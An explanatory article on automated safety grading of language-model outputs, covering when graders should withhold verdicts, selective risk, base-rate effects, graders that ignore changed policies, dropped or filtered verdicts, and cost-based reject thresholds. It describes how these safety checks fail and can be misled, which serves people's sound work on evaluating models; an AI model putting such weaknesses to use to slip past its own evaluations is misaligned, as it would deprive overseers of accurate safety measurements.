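# When automated safety graders should abstain rather than issue a verdict

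## How automated safety grading works and what abstaining means

Automated safety grading is the use of one AI model, or sometimes a simpler program, to label another AI model's outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers use it when they test a language model before release. They send the model hundreds or thousands of requests for help with things like weapons, fraud and self-harm, and then need to know which responses gave harmful help and how often. People can read and label the responses, but this is slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, says graders are attractive because they can label very large numbers of responses and apply the same criteria to every model. It also tells evaluators to check the grader against human judgements on a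 representative sample. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial safety testing, but the advice to check graders against human judgements applies at least as strongly there.

Most pipelines take a verdict from the grader on every item. A pipeline can instead abstain, which means it deliberately issues no verdict on an item and usually passes it to a stronger grader or a human reviewer.

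### One item through the pipeline

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers judge attacks on language models, describes a model responding to a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. An automated grader receives the request, the response and a written policy that sets out what counts as unsafe. It returns a verdict, pass for safe or fail for unsafe. The pipeline stores the verdict for each item, then divides the number of fails by the number of items to get the reported rate of unsafe responses.

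Graders can disagree even about the pizza headline. The crudest kind searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", finds none, and fails the response. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms may pass or fail it, depending on whether the list includes misinformation. A human reader would probably pass it, since the joke is very unlikely to do any harm. Among 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its failures), Wan and colleagues counted 39 that used classifiers, 35 that used a language model as judge, 14 that matched refusal phrases and 13 that used human annotators. Many papers used more than one method.

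Some recent graders take the policy as an input. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models trained to label content by reasoning from whatever policy the user supplies. On an internal test, the larger model got 46.3% of items right. The test was strict, since an item counted only if the labels were correct under several policies at once, but the result is still a reason not to trust such labels without checking them.

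Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example of published grading results. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reported a harmless response rate of 94.67% when testers reached the model directly, and 99.53% on the consumer site, where the model receives standing instructions about safety. Anthropic made the grading deliberately conservative, so some of the roughly 5% of direct responses that were not graded harmless were borderline. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many such responses discouraged drug use but still counted against the model.

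OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar figure, called the "safe completion rate", and cautions against comparing it with scores in older system cards because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The rate depends on the grader and the policy as well as the model.

### A release decision with 1,000 responses

Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses to harmful requests to grade before it releases a model. It will delay the release if more than 6% of them are unsafe. It also wants a list of the unsafe ones so its engineers can work out what went wrong. In truth, 50 responses are unsafe, so the base rate (the share of unsafe items in the set) is 5%. These counts are hypothetical but close to those in a study by Wan and colleagues, where the human annotator labelled 48 of 1,040 responses as successful attacks.

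The grader gives a verdict on all 1,000 items, with these results:

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response | 40 | 10 (false passes) | 50 |
| Safe response | 30 (false failures) | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A false pass occurs when the grader passes an unsafe response, and a false failure occurs when it fails a safe one. The developer can see only the bottom row, where it reads an unsafe rate of 7%. It therefore delays the release, although the true rate was under the developer's limit.

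The grader was right on 960 items, only 10 more than a program that passed everything would have been. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when unsafe responses are rare. Safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly failing about 3% of the safe ones produces 30 fails, nearly as many as the 40 that the grader gets by catching four-fifths of the unsafe ones. Almost half of the responses on the list that reaches the engineers are therefore safe.

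The base rate also depends on the choice of requests. OpenAI built its benchmark for Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that error rates there do not represent average production traffic. A grader that makes tolerably few errors on such a set could still be wrong in most of the failures it reports on everyday conversations, where unsafe responses are presumably much rarer.

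### Withholding a verdict

A pipeline can decide when to abstain by using a confidence score, which is meant to estimate how likely a verdict is to be right. The simplest rule is to issue the verdict when confidence reaches a fixed threshold and abstain otherwise. The score itself needs checking, both for whether it matches how often verdicts are right and for whether wrong verdicts score lower than right ones. Researchers have studied classifiers with a "reject option" since 1970, long before language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of that work, starts from the problem that an ordinary model always returns a prediction, even when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

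Two numbers describe what an abstaining grader does. Coverage is the share of items on which it issues a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, who built an abstaining grader for factual answers, write the second as

R(t) = E[W | U ≤ t]

where U is the grader's uncertainty about an item, t is the highest uncertainty at which the pipeline still issues a verdict, and W is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. In other words, set aside every item above the threshold and take the average error of the rest.

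If the developer's pipeline abstains on the 100 items with the lowest confidence, coverage drops to 90%. If those items contain 28 of the grader's 40 errors, 12 wrong verdicts remain among 900: four false passes and eight false failures. Selective risk is 1.3%, down from an error rate of 4%. Had the pipeline picked 100 items at random, about 36 errors would have remained and the error rate would have stayed at 4%, so the improvement depends on abstaining where the grader is more likely to be wrong. Real graders can do this to some degree. In *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark for language models that moderate content, Qwen2.5-32B had an error rate of 13.6% at half coverage when it abstained at random, and 4.4% when it kept the half on which it was most confident.

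When graders cannot abstain, people who use their verdicts cannot see which ones were uncertain. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders over the same 1,040 responses. All eight passed 918 of them and all eight failed 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a single human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Each grader still returned a plain verdict on all 112. Badshah and colleagues call such failures silent, because a wrong verdict looks exactly like a right one and carries its error into the next decision. Human labels can hide doubt in the same way. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could mark a response as unsure and come back to it, but gave every response a final label of success or failure.

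A grader that abstains on all 1,000 items makes no false passes or false failures, but the developer still has to read all 1,000 responses. Selective risk alone therefore doesn't show whether a grader is useful, because a grader can usually lower it by answering fewer items. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, which means that each method answers the same share of items and the better one gets fewer of them wrong.

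### Abstaining graders and refusing models

The literature uses "abstention" for another behaviour that is easy to confuse with a grader's abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as a language model's refusal to answer a query, which includes both "I don't know" and refusals on grounds of harm. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where the model declines because an answer would be unsafe, even if it could give one, from epistemic abstention, where it lacks the basis for a reliable answer.

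When a tested model refuses a request or abstains from answering a question, the grader still has a response to label. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, uses a second language model to decide whether the tested model's answer counts as an abstention. In a safety evaluation, a clear refusal of a bomb-making request should get a confident pass. The grader itself abstains only when the pipeline withholds a verdict about the response, whatever the response was.

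Automated graders can mistake refusals for harmful responses. OpenAI's Moderation service, one of the eight graders that Wan and colleagues compared, flagged 34 responses from the model Llama-3 that the human annotator had not counted as harmful. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of the 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The service scored each response without the request, and Wan and colleagues attributed these errors to the mention of bombs. A response can therefore be hard to grade even when the tested model refuses.

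### Decisions on items and estimates of a rate

The developer wants its grader to do two tasks. The list for the engineers requires a correct decision on each item, while the comparison with the 6% limit requires only a correct total. Machine-learning researchers call the second task quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) gives the example of tweet sentiment, where researchers usually care only about the share of tweets in each class, not the true class of an individual tweet.

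A grader can misclassify many individual responses and still get the overall rate right. One of the language-model judges tested by Wan and colleagues, which rated harm from 1 to 5, missed 16 of the 48 labelled successes and wrongly added 16 others. Its total was still 48, so its rate of 4.6% matched the human rate exactly, even though a third of the responses it counted as harmful were wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes how false positives and false negatives can cancel out in this way, and warns that counting an imperfect classifier's predictions is still a flawed method.

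Some algebra shows why. Let p be the base rate, m the share of unsafe responses that the grader passes, and f the share of safe responses that it fails. The reported rate q is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The errors cancel only when the grader passes as many unsafe responses as it fails safe ones, which depends on how common unsafe responses are. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a grader that passes 20% of unsafe responses and fails 1% of safe ones will fail almost exactly 5% overall. If 20% are unsafe, it will fail 16.8%, and if 1% are unsafe, it will fail 1.8%, nearly double the true rate. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives a similar example in which a classifier detects 98% of the 100 roofs with solar panels and mislabels 3% of the 900 without them, for a total count of 125.

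These errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Under one type of attack, the human labels gave Llama-2 an unsafe rate of 4.2% and Llama-3 a rate of 5.0%, too close to tell apart. One classifier that Wan and colleagues tested put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's Moderation service put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. A developer choosing between the two models could have found either one safer, depending on which grader it used.

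Abstention helps with decisions about individual responses. The developer's engineers get a list of 39 fails, of which 31 are genuine, plus 100 open cases to review, and the number of unsafe responses that pass falls from ten to four. Abstention may be unnecessary for estimating the overall rate of unsafe responses. If the developer knows m and f from human-labelled items, and the new responses resemble those items, it can solve the equation for p. With the counts in the table, this corrects the reported 7% to 5%.

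Abstention can even distort the measured rate of unsafe responses, because low-confidence items are not a random sample. Suppose 15 of the developer's 100 abstained items are unsafe, three times the base rate, which would be unsurprising given where the eight graders split. If the developer drops all 100 and divides the 39 fails by the 900 verdicts, it gets 4.3%, below the true 5%. The remaining verdicts are more accurate than before, but the rate is too low because dropping the abstained items removes a larger share of the unsafe responses than of the safe ones. To recover the rate, the developer has to label the abstained items, or at least a random sample of them.

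## Deciding which cases deserve no verdict

The developer's pipeline withheld verdicts on the 100 items with the lowest confidence. The developer can't tell the cause of the low confidence from the score alone, though, and the right next step depends on the cause. A second reading may resolve a close call, but it won't help if half the transcript is missing or no written rule covers the case.

### Reasons to abstain

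Some responses are borderline even when the policy is clear. Suppose the policy is to fail any phishing email that a fraudster could send with minor edits. The tested model declines to write one but offers an outline with a subject line, two finished sentences and notes on what the rest should cover. People who understand the rule could still disagree about whether completing that email takes only minor edits. The developer should send the response to a stronger grader or a person for a more careful reading. If a mistake would do little harm, the developer could instead accept the original grader's verdict.

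Sometimes the policy doesn't settle the case. For example, the tested model might write a story in which an accountant explains to her nephew how to launder money through a car wash, when the policy has no rule about fiction. A stronger grader would probably return a verdict, but that would let the grader set the developer's policy. Whoever owns the policy should decide. Once that person writes a rule, the developer should regrade every story in the set, including those that already have confident verdicts.

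Evidence can also be missing, especially when the tested system is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by agents at cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. If a pipeline shortens such a transcript before grading, the excerpt may show the agent opening a customer database but not whether it deleted the records. A human reviewer given the same excerpt would lack the same evidence, so the remedy is to fetch the full transcript and grade it again.

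A grader may also have the full text and not know what a word in it means. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders on 194 English prompts built around slang and events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts made no notable difference, so the graders were using the content and not just reacting to a longer prompt. On a second set, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations brought no consistent benefit, probably because the graders already knew most of the regional terms. Fetching context is therefore useful mainly when the grader lacks it.

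Finally, an item may be unlike anything the developer tested the grader on. If the labelled set held only English conversations, nobody knows the grader's error rate on Korean responses or on instructions that the tested model has encoded as strings of numbers. The grader may judge these items well, but the developer should withhold verdicts on all of them until people have labelled a sample and the developer has used it to measure the grader's errors.

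### Ambiguity and novelty

Research on classifiers usually distinguishes two kinds of abstention. One is ambiguity rejection, which Hendrickx and colleagues define as abstaining where a model cannot recover the correct relationship between an item's features and its label. This can happen because the classes overlap, so that items with the same features have different labels, perhaps because a useful feature is missing. It can also happen because the model is too simple for the true pattern, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved boundary. More training data of the same kind solves neither problem.

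Novelty rejection means abstaining on an item that is too different from the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes: no training set covers every situation, attackers construct inputs to mislead the classifier, sensors and other equipment break, and the data changes over time. Attackers matter most in a safety evaluation, where many requests are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

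The phishing outline and the shortened transcript are cases of ambiguity, and the encoded instructions are a case of novelty. The money-laundering story is harder to place. The survey's formal set-up assumes a true relationship between items and labels for the classifier to learn, but the developer's policy doesn't define one for fiction. Until somebody writes that rule, no better classifier or extra feature could separate stories that should pass from stories that should fail. A statistician could still treat the story as a point where the classes overlap, since some annotators would fail it and others would pass it.

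The two categories also need different mechanisms. A confidence threshold is an example of what the survey calls a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's own output to decide when to abstain. It can catch ambiguity, but it depends heavily on the confidence measure. Many models also extrapolate badly, so a grader could be confidently wrong about the encoded instructions. The alternative is a separate filter that compares each item with known examples before it reaches the classifier. Such filters typically catch only novelty, because they are built without information about where the classifier makes mistakes. A pipeline that has to handle both ambiguity and novelty probably needs both mechanisms, although detecting unfamiliar items in live operation is harder. Developers rarely know what a commercial grader was trained on, so in practice the filter has to compare new items with the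 labelled set.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

When the developer checks its grader against human labels, it usually assumes that each item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a single rater can find more than one label reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. They trace it to ambiguity and vagueness. Ambiguity, which they define more narrowly than the survey does, comes from missing linguistic or cultural context, and vagueness comes from an incomplete definition of the property being graded. More context could resolve ambiguity, but vagueness requires a better definition.

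Most labelling tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with response sets, where the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply. The two formats can give very different pictures of the same item. Let a be the share of raters who find only "unsafe" reasonable, c the share who find both labels reasonable, and r the probability that someone in the undecided group picks "unsafe" when forced to choose. The share of forced choices for "unsafe" is then

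a + rc

Suppose 50% of raters choose "unsafe" when forced to pick. Half the raters may firmly believe that the response is unsafe and half that it is safe. Or 35% may find it clearly unsafe and 30% may be undecided and split evenly. Or every rater may be undecided. The share who find "unsafe" at least reasonable, a + c, is 50% in the first case, 65% in the second and 100% in the third, but the forced choices are the same in all three. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "Maybe" option and instructing raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

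This matters because graders and people resolve their indecision differently, and the graders differed even among themselves. Guerdan and colleagues asked models to rate each item ten times in each format. On a summary-fluency task, they estimated how often a model that had chosen the unfavourable label under forced choice would also accept the favourable one. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

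The study's best-known example uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. In an early version of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh when scored against forced-choice human ratings, but Mistral Small ranked first when scored against response sets. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions about which comments to filter out. The published version covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, and finds that the usual validation can select a grader that performs as much as 31% worse than the one selected by the study's method.

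Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a probability that a person who chose one label would also have found another reasonable, and varied it over the range they had estimated for the models. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs until that probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The experiments therefore show that the usual validation can pick a poor grader, but how often this happens depends on how often real annotators find more than one label reasonable.

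The developer can find out with a fairly small number of ratings. In the simulations, 100 pairs of ratings in both formats were enough to select graders almost as well as complete response sets did. The items where most annotators accept both labels are also good candidates for abstention. If the labelled set records a single forced label for these items, the developer will mark a grader's verdict right or wrong even though a reasonable person could have given either label.

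### Labels between safe and unsafe

Some graders have a third label. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, can mark content as "controversial", and Nvidia's Aegis scheme includes "Needs Caution". Whether such a label counts as an abstention depends on how the policy defines it.

If "controversial" means content that some services would allow and others would remove, a grader that applies it has made a judgement about the content. A person can check that judgement, and it can be uncertain, for instance when an item lies between "controversial" and "unsafe". The "Maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues recommend works like this, because it has a stated condition. If the grader's instructions are instead to use the third label whenever it can't decide, the label is an abstention. Close calls, shortened transcripts and unknown slang will all get the same label, and the developer won't know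 which remedy to apply. It is better to keep the middle category for content and give the grader separate codes for missing evidence and an unclear policy.

Even when a middle label is well defined, the developer must choose how to count it. Suppose a three-label grader marks 45 of the developer's 1,000 responses as unsafe, 30 as controversial and 925 as safe. The unsafe rate is 4.5% if the controversial responses count as passes and 7.5% if they count as fails, so the choice determines whether the developer meets its limit of 6%. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the ratings should decide how to resolve such cases. A content moderator, for example, may want to remove anything that is toxic on one reasonable reading. The developer should decide before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose whichever count permits the release.

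### Graders that ignore a changed policy

A new rule about fiction helps only if the grader applies it. Alloula and colleagues tested this by giving their 13 graders different safety policies for the same items. With a standard policy, the graders' accuracy on every dataset was within 0.02 of their accuracy with no policy. The standard policy resembled those that AI companies already use, so the graders could score well from what they had learned in training.

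Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a listed harm counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On the multilingual set, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to match the new policies. They changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

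The graders did not simply fail to understand the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues supplied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most of the graders labelled every item correctly. The exceptions were the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which got between 15% and 45% wrong on prompts that were harmful by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with sport. In another test, the graders sorted items into classes "1" and "2", with the same definitions but no mention of safety. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often as when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", but still less often than required.

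The main experiments graded users' requests, which is easier to set up than grading a tested model's responses, but a further test on 1,000 responses gave similar results. Some of the policies were stranger than anything a developer would write, and resistance to changed instructions can be useful when an attacker changes them. Even so, the finding is consistent with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model trained to follow supplied policies, which often failed to label an item correctly under several policies at once.

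A confidence threshold may not catch these errors. Alloula and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but there is no obvious reason for a grader's confidence to drop when it keeps applying its old boundary. The developer can test for the problem by collecting items whose correct label differs between the old policy and the new one, then counting how many verdicts change. If the fiction rule should change 30 verdicts and the grader changes only ten, the pipeline should abstain on every story, regardless of confidence, until the developer finds a grader or a wording that works. Agreement with human labels under the standard policy can't replace this test, because the more accurate graders weren't consistently better at following a changed policy.

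### Verdicts that go missing by accident

An abstention is deliberate, but graders also fail to return verdicts for reasons unrelated to doubt. A grader may refuse to read harmful text, a provider's content filter may block the request, the output may be unreadable, or the run may crash. Refusals and blocked requests are a particular risk in safety evaluations because the material is harmful by design. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* tests whether agents decline harmful requests, and according to its documentation, the company's content filter can reject some of the adversarial prompts sent to the judge. DataRobot marks those items as inconclusive rather than scoring them as zero.

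Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a more detailed scheme. Its *Scoring Policy* separates a verdict on the tested model, an error in the scoring process, and an "unscored" result, where the grader ran but produced no usable verdict. Inspect stores an unscored result as NaN ("not a number"), usually with the reason "grader_failed", and leaves it out of the average. If a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade, and it continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of one out of two.

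How a failed output is treated depends on whether it came from the tested model or the grader. If the tested model gives an answer in the wrong format, Inspect's answer-matching scorers mark it incorrect and keep it in the average. If the grader's output is unreadable, the item goes unscored. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* counts a blocked response from the tested model as a refusal, which makes sense because the user would have received nothing harmful. A block on the grader's output gives no information about the tested model's response.

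In Inspect, a panel of graders assigns a grade only when more than half of its members return it, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. Unreadable votes don't lower the number required, so one pass and two unreadable outputs from a panel of three leave the item unscored. An evaluation tool from Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, excludes graders that crashed and flags the affected question, so that an item can't pass on simple automatic checks alone when every grader was unreachable.

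Custom code can still turn a missing verdict into a number. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect converts any text grade it doesn't recognise, including "pass", to 0.0 by default. Zero also means different things in different tests. DataRobot gives an unsafe response a zero, whereas zero is the best possible score on the harm scale in UK AISI's *StrongREJECT*, an evaluation of resistance to attacks. A pipeline that fills gaps with zeros would therefore add failures to one test and passes to the other. StrongREJECT avoids this by skipping invalid responses.

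Suppose a content filter stops the developer's grader from reading 40 of the 1,000 responses. Filters react to harmful text, so suppose 25 of the 40 are unsafe responses that the grader would have failed and 15 are safe ones that it would have passed. If the pipeline records all 40 as passes, the number of fails drops from 70 to 45 and the reported rate from 7% to 4.5%. This is close to the true 5% only because the missing fails happen to offset the 30 false failures. The number of unsafe responses recorded as passes rises from 10 to 35.

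The damage is clearer when the developer corrects the rate for the grader's known errors. The correction that turned 7% into 5% now turns 4.5% into 1.7%, about a third of the true rate. Leaving out the 40 items, as Inspect does, gives 45 fails among 960 verdicts, which corrects to 2.0%. If the developer counts all 40 as fails, the corrected rate is 7.0% and the release stops. Inspect shows that the 40 verdicts are missing, but the developer still has to get them from another grader or a person.

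A cap on failures can stop a badly broken run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that ends an evaluation at the first error by default, but can instead tolerate errors in a chosen share of items. The documentation's example of 10% would let the developer lose 100 items, twice the number of unsafe responses in the set. Unreadable grades may not count towards the limit, because Inspect records them as unscored rather than as errors. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that when a tested model refuses a task, the item is normally still scored and typically gets a zero, just like a real failure. An optional setting turns refusals into errors, and it can cover graders as well.

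Retrying a failed item can introduce its own bias. UK AISI points out that if certain inputs trigger errors, they get more attempts than the rest. In Inspect, a retry after a grader's connection fails can also rerun the whole item, including the tested model's response. If a filter returned an error because the original response was dangerous, the retry could replace it with a milder one and grade that instead. The developer should save the original response and rerun only the grader.

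## Turning the costs of errors and review into thresholds

The developer abstained on the 100 items with the lowest confidence, but 100 was an arbitrary choice. Reviewing more items catches more errors but takes more reviewer time. To choose a number, the developer has to weigh the time a review takes against the harm of a wrong verdict, and needs the probability that each response is unsafe. We assume for now that the grader reports this probability accurately and that human reviewers are always right.

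### Chow's rule

The simplest version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Let p now be the probability that one particular response is unsafe, not the base rate of the whole set. A grader that picks the likelier label is wrong with probability 1 − max(p, 1 − p). If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, a verdict has an expected cost of 1 − max(p, 1 − p), and abstaining costs c. The pipeline should therefore abstain when

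max(p, 1 − p) < 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, the pipeline abstains when its confidence is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the pipeline abstains below 80% confidence. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes how errors fall as rejections rise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) follows most of the literature in assuming that c is below 0.5. With two labels, a random guess is right half the time, so its expected cost is half that of an error, and a review that costs more than this is never worthwhile.

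The rule also limits how much review it can create. Every item it sends to review has an error probability above c, so the share of items sent to review, multiplied by c, can't exceed the error rate the grader would have if it never abstained. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves a form of this inequality. The developer's grader is wrong on 4% of items, so with c at 0.2, at most 20% of the items, or 200 responses, can qualify for review. If the pipeline abstained on 400, the developer would know that the grader's probabilities were wrong.

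### When a false pass costs more than a false failure

In a safety evaluation, a false pass and a false failure rarely cost the same. Let C_FP be the cost of a false pass, C_FF the cost of a false failure and C_R the cost of a review. (Many papers use FP for "false positive", which in safety grading usually means a false failure.) If the response is unsafe with probability p, passing it has an expected cost of p·C_FP, failing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FF, and reviewing it costs C_R either way.

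Review is cheaper than passing when p is above C_R/C_FP, and cheaper than failing when p is below 1 − C_R/C_FF. The pipeline should abstain when both hold:

C_R/C_FP < p < 1 − C_R/C_FF

This range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which rearranges to

C_R < C_FP·C_FF / (C_FP + C_FF)

If both errors cost 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, the same limit as in Chow's rule.

Suppose the developer sets the cost of a false pass at 100, a false failure at 10 and a review at 2. The unit could be dollars or minutes of staff time, since only the ratios affect the thresholds. The pipeline should abstain when p is between 0.02 and 0.80. Passing a response therefore requires a 98% probability that it is safe, while failing one requires only an 80% probability that it is unsafe.

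| Probability that the response is unsafe | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of failing | Cost of review | Cheapest action | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Pass | −1 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 9.7 | 2 | Review | 1 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 9.4 | 2 | Review | 4 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | Review | 3 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 1.5 | 2 | Fail | −0.5 |

If a review costs 10, the pipeline should never abstain. Passing and failing have the same expected cost, 9.1, when p = 1/11, or about 0.09. At any other p, one verdict has a lower expected cost, so a review always costs more than the better verdict. The pipeline should therefore pass everything below 1/11 and fail everything above it. It would fail even a response that is 85% likely to be safe, because a false pass costs ten times as much as a false failure.

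Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, extended the calculation by crediting correct verdicts with a benefit that a rejected case doesn't earn. He tried seven sets of costs on medical records from 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Rejection was worthwhile in only three, because in the other four correct verdicts were worth so much relative to errors that even a doubtful guess was better than rejection. When a missed case cost 100 and a false alarm cost 50, the classifier should have rejected scores between 0.20 and 0.25. When both errors cost four times as much, the range widened to 0.10–0.90, and the classifier rejected 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones. These percentages are rough because only a fifth of the records were available for choosing and testing the thresholds.

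Tortorella's thresholds apply to the classifier's raw score, which need not be a true probability. His method doesn't require one because it uses labelled cases to count the errors each possible cut-off would produce. With his costs, the narrowest range was 0.20 to 0.25, but it would have been 0.30 to 0.375 if the scores had been true probabilities.

### Why one confidence cut-off fails

A single confidence cut-off usually applies to the largest class probability, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues describe in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). For a yes-or-no grader, that probability is max(p, 1 − p), so the same cut-off applies whether the verdict is a pass or a fail.

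No single confidence cut-off works with the developer's costs. An item at p = 0.03 needs review even though the grader is 97% confident in its pass, while an item at p = 0.85 doesn't need review even though the grader is only 85% confident in its fail. Any cut-off strict enough to send the first item to review also sends the second. A cut-off of 98% would catch every pass that needs review, but it would also send all fails between 0.80 and 0.98 to reviewers. A cut-off of 80% would avoid those unnecessary reviews but pass everything below 0.20. Just below 0.20, the expected cost of a pass is nearly 20, about ten times the cost of a review.

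A single cut-off does work if the developer applies it to expected cost instead of confidence. The score for each item is then the expected cost of the better verdict:

min(p·C_FP, (1 − p)·C_FF)

The pipeline abstains when the lowest expected cost of any verdict exceeds C_R, the cost of review. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) shows that when every error costs the same, this rule reduces to the familiar cut-off on the largest probability.

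The grader doesn't need an exact estimate of p, either. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no classifiers, one for each threshold, can reproduce Chow's rule. Their proof assumes equal error costs, but the argument also works here, because the developer needs to know only whether p is above 0.02 and whether it is above 0.80. A response gets a fail whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be unsafe, so accuracy matters most near the two thresholds. The developer could run a strict grader that fails any response at least 2% likely to be unsafe and a lenient one that fails only responses at least 80% likely to be unsafe, then abstain when only the strict grader fails a response.

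### What the 100 reviews were worth

The counts from the developer's evaluation are enough to price its options.

| Policy | False passes | False failures | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a verdict on every item | 10 | 30 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Review 100 items at random | 9 | 27 | 100 | 1,370 |
| Review the 100 least confident items | 4 | 8 | 100 | 680 |
| Review all 1,000 items | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

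Reviewing the 100 least confident items roughly halves the total cost. Reviewing 100 random items costs slightly more than reviewing none, because the reviews cost 200 and prevent errors that would have cost only 130. The errors in the 100 least confident items would cost 820 in total, so reviewing that batch is worthwhile as long as each review costs no more than 8.2.

The batch consists of 69 passes, six of them wrong, and 31 fails, 22 of them wrong. The grader also issued 39 fails with higher confidence, eight of them wrong. Leaving those 39 as they are costs 80, and reviewing them would cost 78. The costs are nearly equal because these items are 79.5% likely to be unsafe, just below the upper threshold of 80%.

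The costs of errors can also show that confidence is the wrong basis for choosing what to review. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checks its language-model grader against human labels on 500 responses. The grader made 43 false failures and three false passes. At the developer's costs of 10 per false failure and 100 per false pass, the totals are 430 and 300, which are closer than the counts.

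However, 37% of that sample was unsafe, compared with 5% of the developer's set. If the error rates stayed the same, the grader would make about 130 false failures on the developer's 1,000 responses and probably no more than one false pass. Reviewing the roughly 180 fails would cost 360, while accepting them all would cost about 1,300, so the developer should review every fail but could accept every pass without review. All 43 false failures in the *SARSteer* check began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless advice or explanation, so a reviewer could probably clear most such errors quickly.

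### Fixed costs, fixed budgets and fixed error limits

Developers often can't put the three costs in the same unit, because reviews take hours and a false pass may endanger somebody. Franc and colleagues compare three ways to pose the problem, two of which don't require a cost for abstention. In the first, described above, the developer states the costs and minimises their expected total. In the second, the developer fixes the coverage, which amounts to fixing a review budget, and minimises selective risk. In the third, the developer sets the highest selective risk it will accept and maximises coverage.

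Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The pipeline ranks items by the expected cost of their verdicts, issues verdicts on those below some threshold and abstains on those above it. The three differ only in where they put the threshold. If several items tie at the threshold, the pipeline may have to choose among them at random to hit its target exactly. A grader that reports confidence only in round numbers will produce many ties.

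A fixed review budget suits a developer who already employs reviewers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends it when the cost of an abstention is hard to specify precisely and the bottleneck is how fast reviewers can work. It works less well for comparing models. If one model produces 40 responses worth reviewing and another produces 150, a budget of 100 spends 60 unnecessary reviews on the first and leaves 50 doubtful verdicts unreviewed on the second. Thresholds based on fixed costs would apply the same standard to both models.

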